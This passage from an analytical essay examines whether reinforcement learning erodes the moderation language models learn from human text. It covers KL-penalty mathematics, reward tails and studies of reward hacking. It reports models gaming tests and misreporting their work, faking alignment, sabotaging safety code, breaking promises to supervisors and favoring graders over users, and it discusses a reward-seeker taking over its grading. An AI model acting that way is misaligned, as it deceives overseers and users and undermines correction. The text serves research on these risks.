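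This situation also weakens the reply about attention. Cohen and Hutter's simple model leaves out everything that happens after the computation ends, so it can't explain the scores if published forecasts change the outcomes that determine them. A learner then has good reason to adopt a model that includes the outside world. The reply therefore holds for a network trained on a fixed collection of text, but not for a forecaster that keeps learning from the results of its published predictions.

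### How to tell search for prediction from outcome pursuit

Finding look-ahead inside a network does not settle what the look-ahead is for. A better test would compare cases where accurate prediction and a favored outcome require different outputs:

| Test | If search serves prediction | If the network pursues outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Change whether an output will have real effects | The output changes only as much as a person's would | The output shifts further toward certain effects |
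| Offer a forecast with two self-fulfilling answers | The network gives the answer that a human forecaster would | It favors the answer with the effects it pursues, such as an easily predicted future |
| Let the network write long passages at a temperature of 1 | The text is about as varied as human text | If the goal is accuracy, the text drifts toward whatever is easiest to predict |
| Suppress its representation of future consequences | Its predictions of human text get worse | Its choices change, but its predictions of human text may not get worse |

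Researchers would need to run these tests on base models, since post-training could itself teach a model to pursue outcomes. The human comparison also matters because people write more carefully when an email will really be sent. No single result would be conclusive. For example, text can become repetitive because ordinary errors build up, and a deceptive agent could pass any test it recognized as one.

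Chess provides a cleaner test because a player's mistakes are easy to identify. A network that only predicts should make the same mistakes as the player it learned from, even when its look-ahead finds a better move, while a network that chooses moves to win should avoid them. Maia, which was trained on human games, often reproduces the exact blunders that people make. This is consistent with prediction, but it doesn't show whether Maia looks ahead at all.

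## Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model

Reward alone contains no information about how people usually act, so training on it can undo whatever moderation a network learned from text. To limit this, developers can penalize the policy for moving away from its starting model. In principle, the model can then improve while its behavior stays recognizably human. But the penalty protects less than it seems to, and many training recipes of 2025 and 2026 leave it out.

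### The objective and its solution

Let π₀(a) be the base model's probability for action a, which can be a whole reply. Training adjusts the policy π to maximize:

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the base model. A very large β keeps the policy almost identical to the base model, and a β of zero makes the objective plain reward maximization. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that plain maximization would lead the policy to produce only the highest-scoring text even if the reward were perfect, because the objective has no term that rewards variety. They cite translation, summarization and dialogue systems that became repetitive or less fluent when trained this way.

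To find the best policy for other values of β, write out the divergence and combine the two sums:

J(π) = −β Σ π(a) log [π(a) / (π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β))]

The denominator becomes a probability distribution once it is divided by its total, Z:

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(b) exp(r(b)/β)

Substituting π\* into the objective gives:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so J is highest when the last divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π\*. The ideal policy therefore multiplies each action's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same short proof.

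Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the base model supplies the prior probabilities, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π\* is the updated distribution. In this view, the trained model is still a predictor, in effect updated on the evidence that its output should score well. They think the penalty explains the method's success better than the reward does, because maximizing reward alone degrades models and some methods that only minimize a divergence work well. They admit their account doesn't yet explain some experimental patterns, such as why reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

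This reading gives some reason to expect moderation, but strong evidence can overwhelm a prior. Suppose that the base model takes an extreme action once in a million times, and that this action gets a reward of 1 and every other action gets 0. At β = 0.1, the action's probability is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before rescaling, and becomes about 2.2%. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the probability becomes about 99.8%.

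The change is abrupt because making an action certain moves the policy a fixed distance from the base model, whatever the value of β. For a one-in-a-million action, that distance is ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats. The penalty is β times the distance, so it is 1.38 at β = 0.1, which is more than the action's reward, but only 0.69 at β = 0.05. The two options are equally likely when β is about 0.072. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it is under the base model. This cap works like the quantilizer's 1/q, but it grows exponentially with 1/β.

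A well-chosen penalty can still help. In Gans's example, where the flawed reward slightly favors the rare output C, the ideal policies are:

| β | A | B | C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The best β depends on how wrong the reward is, which developers usually don't know. The penalty may also add little compared with stopping training early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports experiments in which an explicit penalty gave more proxy reward than early stopping at the same distance from the base model, but no more true reward.

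These formulas describe a fully optimized policy. Actual training can reinforce only actions the model samples, and an action with a one-in-a-million probability has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 samples. A weak optimizer may therefore never find the action that the optimized policy favors, but a stronger one that deliberately explores might.

### Close to the imitator but far from the people

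The example assumes that the base model's probabilities are right. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell) examines what happens when the base model has only learned to imitate people.

Imitation training makes KL(people ‖ base model) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy ‖ base model) small. Safety depends on KL(policy ‖ people), which can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

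Suppose an agent that handles payments learned from managers who would never empty the account. The imitator had too little training data to rule this out and gives it a probability of 0.1%, so the managers' KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy that empties the account 10% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37 nats from the imitator, so a penalty with a β of 0.1 would subtract less than 0.04 from its reward. Yet the policy's divergence from the managers is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

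The imitator would rarely empty the account if its actions were sampled directly. Reinforcement learning is dangerous here because it selects for whichever unlikely actions earn the most reward.

### Why unprecedented events weaken the penalty

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator that uses the universal prior, which favors short programs. Trusted people choose the first actions, and an agent with a utility function U then takes over. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x, and let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. For any score v below the best achievable, some policy scores more than v while its total divergence from the imitator, from then on, stays below:

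Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits

Here ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the whole history so far, and d is a small constant. The product vξ tells a search program when it has found a good enough policy. Cohen and colleagues concede that this term is harder to interpret than the others. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any program that might describe how people act. Add an instruction to search for a policy that scores above v, and to follow it once E happens.
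2. The instruction adds at most Δ bits, so the altered program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's starting weight.
3. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights.
4. When E happens, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight is on programs that switch to high-scoring behavior. An agent that makes the same switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

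If Δ were 30 bits, for example, the switch would add at most 20.8 nats to the agent's divergence from the base model. At β = 0.01, that is a one-time penalty of about 0.2, while the agent might collect extra reward at every later step. The imitator on its own might make the switch only about once in a billion times, so this result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's confidence in pure imitators. But it does limit their reply that data will soon outweigh a preference for simple explanations, because data can't provide evidence against a program based on what it would do in a situation that has never occurred.

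More training data hardly helps. The amount of data doesn't appear in the bound, and it matters only because a larger dataset includes more of the simple events, so the ones that remain unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent could also imitate people until an unprecedented event occurs, keeping all of its permitted divergence from the base model for afterward.

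The paper's concern about high-scoring policies depends on an extra assumption, that a sufficiently capable agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it. The theorem shows that the penalty allows near-optimal policies, but not that these would be catastrophic or that training would find them.

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. A 1% limit would let an agent give a 1% probability to the highest-scoring plan, even if the base model imitated people perfectly and people would never choose that plan. A finite KL divergence would rule that plan out, because it requires the agent to give zero probability to anything that has zero probability under the base model.

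### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this kind of failure in a real language model. Mistral's base model Mixtral-8x7B played a student in a written conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. After each of the student's replies, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

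The agent's policy started from the same Mixtral model. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a good setting. With a lower penalty, the agent ignored it once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and with a higher penalty, the agent never learned anything. They instead gave the agent a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They kept three runs at each budget and discarded a fourth 10-nat run because the agent had learned too little.

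With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so a long series of silences produced a high total reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. Ten nats were too few for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee the student's silence, but it still used nearly all of them moving toward the same pattern.

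An older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to making a pattern about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from the people who produced the data than from the model that imitated them, as the theory predicts.

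They then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Starting the pattern used some of the budget, but continuing it used almost none. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation, since behavior can change completely even when the average per token is small.

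The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow, with only a small penalty for leaving the base model. It doesn't test whether near-optimal strategies are generally simple, because silence happened to be simple and well rewarded. The silent teacher also made less effort than a person would, which isn't extreme in the sense that matters for moderation. A more capable agent could follow a simple strategy that does more harm and still incur only a small penalty.

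### Penalizing distance from a cautious imitator

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to replace the ordinary base model with the imitator that asks for help when its models of a person disagree. As long as that imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy's divergence from the person is then no greater than its divergence from the cautious imitator:

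KL(policy ‖ person) ≤ KL(policy ‖ cautious imitator)

If a policy's KL divergence from the cautious imitator is at most 10 nats, its divergence from the person is therefore also at most 10 nats. If the person would never empty the account, the imitator gives that action zero probability, so no policy within the limit can take it.

There may be no policy that stays within the allowed divergence from the imitator. If the imitator's models disagree about everything, every action exceeds the limit, and the agent must ask a person instead. The imitator also remains hard to build in practice, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend approximating it with several networks where a catastrophe is possible.

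They also acknowledge that staying close to human behavior could limit superhuman ability. They expect their method to allow somewhat superhuman, non-catastrophic performance, but not the best performance possible. A strict penalty would also discourage some steps toward a cure for malaria that people would never have thought of, even though they could recognize the cure as good.

The main weakness of the warning is that the theorem concerns an imitator nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues reply that this imitator is an extremely careful and open-minded reasoner, so better training may bring real networks closer to it. They grant that Mixtral and their training method were too weak to confirm the theory directly.

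### Rare errors with very large rewards

The penalty can also fail even if the base model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly the probability of error falls as errors get larger. It falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

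If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the base model but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous proxy reward.

Suppose the base model's chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy that raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the base model's chance of a score above t were e^(−t), each change would add about 10 to the average reward and produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

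True utility hardly improves in the heavy-tailed case, because when V is light-tailed, a policy very close to the base model must have almost the same average V as the base model's, however high its proxy reward. If V and X are instead both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, true utility grows without limit as developers lower β.

Kwa and colleagues found the same split for an agent that picks at random among options scoring above some threshold. They suggest this as a model of satisficing, and a quantilizer works the same way. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the utility's, raising the threshold eventually selects only for error, and average true utility returns to where it started. A satisficer that sets a very high threshold on a flawed measure may therefore do no better on average than if it had picked at random with no threshold.

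They tested whether two openly available reward models had heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring sequences also found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would have increased the divergence from the base model by more than 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But they searched a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so they can't rule out rare extremes.

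Light tails don't guarantee that a reward is safe to optimize, because in practice the error and the true utility are probably not independent. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw real quality fall under heavy optimization. They also note that the low-divergence policies in their theorem are only one family of high-scoring policies, so training may not find them. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked so far.

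Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes the problem, and a check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise is already limited in this way. But a limit can distort the goal. If a trading program's reward stops at some maximum, the program has no incentive to make gains or avoid losses beyond it. The one-in-a-million example and the unprecedented-event theorem would also still hold under a limit, since both already use scores between 0 and 1.

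*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making rare outcomes much more likely. In the 1/t³ example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5 nats for the policy that makes scores above 1,000 more likely and 18.4 nats for the one that does so for scores above a million, so the more extreme policy gets the larger penalty. The paper proves that any fixed limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average reward for a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails, though not power laws like 1/t³.

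### Whether developers still use the penalty

The abstract of Cohen and colleagues' paper says that all leading language models are trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. Published training recipes no longer support this claim. Many use GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO originally included the penalty, but *DAPO* (2025), an influential variant, drops it. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (May 2026) describes large open reinforcement learning systems as having converged on omitting it.

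The reasons for removing the penalty are mostly practical. *GLM-5* (2026) describes removing it to speed up improvement. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) leaves it out because a second copy of the model wouldn't fit in the memory of the project's two processors. *Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that the model moves far from its starting point even with the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removal common practice and reports that it caused neither instability nor over-optimization.

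Most of these systems still clip their updates, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. In *Gazal-R1*, the limit on increases is 28%. Clipping limits each change but not the total change over many rounds. A token that started with a probability of one in a million could approach certainty after about 56 such increases, if training kept sampling and rewarding it.

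Experiments on removing the penalty have had mixed results. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found little difference for a small model, whose average accuracy was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. In *APO* (2025), a model that also handles images learned to reason faster without the penalty, but later declined and did worse on general tests. *GUI-Libra* (2026) found clearer harm in agents trained to operate graphical interfaces. Without the penalty, their reward kept rising in training while their performance on separate evaluations fell, and their choices became much less varied. These studies measured skill and stability, so they provide little evidence about whether the penalty keeps behavior moderate.

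Some developers keep a weak penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies its strength by subject and reports that weakening or omitting it can improve results in mathematics. *Euston* (2026) uses a coefficient of 0.001 and says this gives the policy substantial freedom. At that value, an ideal optimizer would favor an answer with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model for only 0.014 more reward. This calculation shows how little the penalty guarantees, not how these models behave, because real training usually stops far short of the ideal and GRPO often rescales rewards.

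Where a penalty remains, it may not measure distance from a model of human text. *Euston* started from a model that had already learned to reason from another AI's outputs. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) measures distance from a moving average of the policy's own recent versions, so the reference shifts with the policy. The last stage of training in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) minimizes divergence from more than ten specialist models, each already trained with reinforcement learning. This pulls the final model toward the specialists' behavior, including any immoderate habits they learned from their rewards.

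## What reinforcement learning changes in trained language models

The last premise of the argument for moderation is that later training leaves the habits learned from human text largely in place. Many developers no longer penalize distance from the base model, so the premise depends on what reinforcement learning does without that penalty. Studies of real models suggest that it changes the weights very little and preserves most general skills, but it can still change what a model aims at.

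### Small changes in the weights

Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning altered only 5% to 30% of the parameters in the ten language models they examined. Rounding may explain part of this. Many developers store parameters with only two or three significant digits, so a very small adjustment leaves the stored number unchanged.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found an even simpler pattern in eight models. Most of a network's parameters are in large matrices, and the change reinforcement learning makes to each matrix can be split into components of decreasing size. The largest component alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. In a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, which has 16 million entries, about 8,000 numbers can describe this component. The component also changed almost linearly during training,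 so the researchers could extrapolate from an early stage and keep more than 96% of the final reasoning performance.

That one component contained nearly all of the gain in reasoning, so a simple change in the weights had a large effect on what the models could do. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* also says that a change of this simplest kind is enough to make a model write out long chains of reasoning. Conversely, reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes almost every number in the layer's matrices but doesn't affect the output. Evidence about moderation therefore has to come from how models behave.

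### Less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples

The best evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model's existing behavior only slightly comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The researchers trained copies of the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Some copies learned from example answers, and others by reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. On unrelated benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge and programming, the copies trained by reinforcement learning scored nearly as well as before, while those trained on examples scored much worse, especially after learning mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same difference.

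The KL divergence from the starting model to the trained one, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The size and sparsity of the weight changes were much weaker, unreliable predictors.

An example shows why the two kinds of training can differ on this measure. Suppose that a model solves a problem by four methods, each 20% of the time, and fails the other 20%. Here are two trained versions that both succeed 99% of the time:

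| | Each of the four methods | Failure | KL(starting model ‖ trained model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods kept in proportion | 24.75% each | 1% | 0.43 nats |
| One method favored | 96%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 2.08 nats |

Fine-tuning on examples that all use one method produces something like the second version. Reinforcement learning tends toward the first, because it starts from the model's own attempts and strengthens whichever ones succeed. Shenfeld and colleagues proved in a simplified setting that it converges to the successful policy closest to the starting model. They attributed its smaller amount of forgetting to this closeness. Fine-tuning on examples they designed to keep the divergence as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

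If training only removed failures and kept the relative probabilities of the successes the same, the result would be a quantilizer with q equal to the model's original success rate. On a task the model already solved half the time, no output could become more than twice as likely, which leaves little room for extreme behavior. On a task it solved once in a thousand attempts, an output could become 1,000 times as likely. The limit is therefore weakest on hard problems, where developers have the most to gain from reinforcement learning. A success is any output the grader accepts, including one that cheats.

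The benchmarks measured skills and knowledge, so they don't show whether the model became more willing to take shortcuts or more ruthless in pursuing its tasks.

### Narrower outputs and the role of luck

In practice, training often does more than remove failures, and can make a model's choices much less varied, as it did in *GUI-Libra*. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* describes this loss of variety with a market analogy in which each pattern of behavior is a trader. Next-token prediction makes the traders who predict human text rich. Post-training then moves money among them, and those who represent anything other than the assistant's manner lose most of theirs. The essay links this to chat models' weakness at creative writing.

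Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" process, in which a behavior that is common at the start gets more chances to earn reward and so becomes more common. This gives the starting model a lasting influence, but it also amplifies luck. If two methods work equally well and one happens to appear more often in the first few batches, it may remain more common.

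*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, was trained on rewards it gave itself. The model answered 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, and scored each answer from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Sixty training runs started from the same model. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, some professed love for the universe, and one praised its own draft as complete and worthy of full marks. The original model always identified itself as Qwen, but trained versions took on other identities, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

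Zhong calls this a toy project, and few developers would let a model of that size choose its own reward. The result still counts against the idea that a character learned earlier will survive any later training, because 600 training steps with no outside standard were enough to replace this model's character.

Less variety can make a model's behavior more or less moderate. The model may stop taking the rare drastic actions it learned from text, but if a drastic action earned the reward, the loss of variety makes that action routine.

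### How the starting model still shapes values

Ordinary preference training seems to leave more of the starting model intact. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance honesty and kindness. In one scenario, somebody who thinks a cake deserves one star has to tell the baker how it tasted. People who want to be both informative and kind tend to say something like "not amazing". From many such answers, a mathematical model of polite speech estimates how much weight the speaker puts on being informative, on making the listener feel good, and on appearing to strike a certain balance between the two.

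The researchers trained two open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on two preference datasets with two training methods. Qwen put more weight on giving information than Llama did in every combination. The dataset that emphasizes truthfulness raised that weight in both models, while the one that emphasizes harmlessness raised the weight on the listener's feelings. Neither dataset made the two models converge. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

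This is reasonable evidence that an imitated character can persist through light post-training. It is weaker evidence about next-token prediction, because both starting models had already learned to follow instructions. The preference training also made only one pass through the data.

In a second experiment from the same paper, Murthy and colleagues asked commercial chat models to be informative, kind or both, as an earlier study had asked people to be. The weight the models gave to each value moved in a sensible direction but much further than it did in people. Simon thought that people often accept an option only if it is good enough on several scales at once. A model that largely drops one value when a prompt mentions another has copied that habit imperfectly. The models had been through extensive post-training, so the experiment doesn't show which stage of training was responsible.

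### Traits that spread without a reward of their own

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait from one generation to the next. Let s(a) measure how strongly output a shows the trait, and let ω(a) be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that depends only on the text, the change in its average level T is:

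ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Suppose that half of a model's answers flatter the user, and that 60% of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 40% of the others. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.1 and of each wrong one by 0.9. Flattering answers then rise from 50% to 51% of the total, even though the reward depends only on correctness. A trait that appears in no output cannot spread this way, because it cannot correlate with reward.

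Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a hint about the answer, and its reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong. The equation closely tracked this change.

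Relying on the hints was a good strategy for this model. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a hint that is right half the time doubles the score of a model that can't do the arithmetic. A stronger model could calculate the answer and ignore the hint, but it may still learn an unwelcome habit on tasks it can't yet do honestly, if that habit improves its chances of success.

### Cheating and broader misalignment

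Cheating on a task's tests is one such habit. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current models routinely hard-code the answers that tests expect, train on test data or play down problems in their work. This is a nuisance, but for moderation it matters more whether learning to cheat changes a model's behavior elsewhere.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, using either extra training documents or instructions in the prompt. One trick was to make a program exit early with a signal that the testing software treated as success. They then ran reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's own training, which they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

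The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to do worse on misalignment tests unrelated to the training tasks. When researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When working as a programming agent on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts then made it behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in some agentic tasks.

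Changing one line of the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The actions and rewards were almost the same under both prompts, but the cheating implied something different about the character doing it. The same was true of the insecure code, which did no harm when the user had asked for it.

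The researchers taught the model how to cheat and picked environments where cheating worked, so the rates don't estimate how often this happens by accident. The results still show that reinforcement learning on programming can produce sabotage that nobody rewarded.

### Siding with the grader

A model that does good work because its grader rewards it looks the same as one that does good work because its users want it, as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

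1. Write thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The documents describe these preferences but never how AI models respond, so that the model has no behavior to copy.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents where the preferences are swapped.
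3. Give both copies the same tasks and measure how much their behavior differs in the grader's favor.

The researchers preferred this method to stating the grader's wishes in a prompt because models can recognize such a prompt as a test. To check the method, they trained three models to please a known authority. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the correct authority each time.

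They then applied it to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, using versions without safety training. Most of the tests concerned harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against leadership and involved no grader, the preference changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

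Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

| How often the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Documents say the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

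The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty was rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Someone who tested it only in the first condition would have concluded that training had improved its character. The late version had broken its promise at a rate close to that 87% before seeing any of the documents.

Some of the models' written reasoning was blunt about the grader. When asked for a random odd number, a late version noticed a stray note that a grader rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. Reasoning about the grader appeared in about 30% of transcripts from tests designed to elicit it, in both versions examined. The big change between early and late training was therefore in how much beliefs about the grader affected behavior. Reading the models' reasoning alone would not have revealed this change.

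Learning to cheat strengthened the effect. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward showed a gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the study on OpenAI's blog, adds that the gap changed far less in a second model, based on Kimi K2.5. That model had also learned to cheat less thoroughly.

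The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a forum post from December 4, describes an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project, and Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so the failure to replicate could be due to the model, the amount of training or the test.

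A reward-seeking model can still behave moderately. If it seeks a good grade, it may do an ordinary job and stop, but its restraint depends on the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model has nothing to anchor its behavior when no grader is present, and that an extreme reward-seeker might try to take control of the grading. People who refuse to cheat a customer whether or not anyone is checking have a different kind of restraint.

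### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work in many environments.

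A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds of any strategy that succeeds in that step's environment by 1.02, and a model takes 1,000 steps, divided equally among ten environments. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced for 100 steps, which multiplies its odds by about 7. Reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards, succeeds in all ten, so if the model carries the strategy from one environment to the next, its odds grow by a factor of about 400 million. It could start out a million times rarer than each of the habits and still become more common than all of them. With a single environment, both would grow at the same rate and the habit would remain more common.

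*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking can start out rarer and still become dominant if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Doing what the user asked also works on almost every task. Varied training tasks favor reward-seeking over narrow tricks, but reward-seeking earns more than sincere helpfulness only on tasks where the grader rewards something users don't want. More accurate grading would leave fewer such tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares training to Bayesian updating, in which the outcome depends both on what training selects and on how likely each motivation was to begin with. A model trained on human text presumably starts with far more examples of people trying to help than of people trying to please an automated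 grader.

### Sincere and feigned niceness

Byrnes's account of the training stages suggests that this starting advantage is temporary. He argues that next-token prediction produces mostly sincere niceness, that preference training then rewards sincere and feigned niceness alike, and that training on task success favors the feigned kind.

Human raters see only the text, and a good pretender writes the same kind words as someone who means them. Reward and sincerity therefore have zero covariance, so by the Price equation, preference training doesn't change the proportion of sincere characters. On a programming task, however, a sincerely honest character reports that it couldn't solve the problem, while a pretender fakes a solution whenever the fake would pass the tests. If one nice character in 100 is feigned, and each training step multiplies the odds of the feigned kind by 1.02, the two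 kinds are equally common after about 232 steps, and only one in 100 is sincere after another 232.

The effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the task is scored. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) contrasts human judges, who may reward an action in one situation but not in another, with a sandbox whose automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Because the sandbox rewards completion in every situation, training there favors an agent that always goes ahead, even where a person would have wanted it to stop.

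The o3 results fit Byrnes's account well. The late version kept its promises when it expected a reward for honesty and usually broke them otherwise, as we would expect if its honesty were feigned. Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in chats and badly as an agent, which is also consistent with feigned good behavior.

Other evidence suggests that the character a model learns from imitating human text still influences its behavior after reinforcement learning. The preference-trained models that Murthy and colleagues studied retained differences that came from their starting points. In the Anthropic study, telling the model it was allowed to cheat removed most of the wider misalignment, even though cheating was still rewarded. If task success alone selected for ruthlessness, that permission should have made little difference. The result makes sense if the model was still inferring what sort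 of character it was playing, as persona selection predicts. Redwood Research describes current misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent, so the effect of reinforcement learning does not yet look like a single-minded pursuit of reward.

The two bodies of evidence come from different amounts and kinds of training. The clearest signs of persistence come from one short round of preference training on models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, where Byrnes would not expect sincerity to decline anyway. The clearest signs of change come from a long run at a leading company that rewarded capability. The versions tested from that run had no safety training, so they don't show how much sincerity developers could have restored afterward. Restoring it would be difficult because, according to Højmark and colleagues, a reward-seeker punished for misbehaving may just update its beliefs about what the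 grader wants.

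## AI-generated text in training data

Reinforcement learning can also affect models that never go through it, because developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote. Let λ be the share of AI-written text in the data. In a given situation, the ideal predictor then gives action a the probability:

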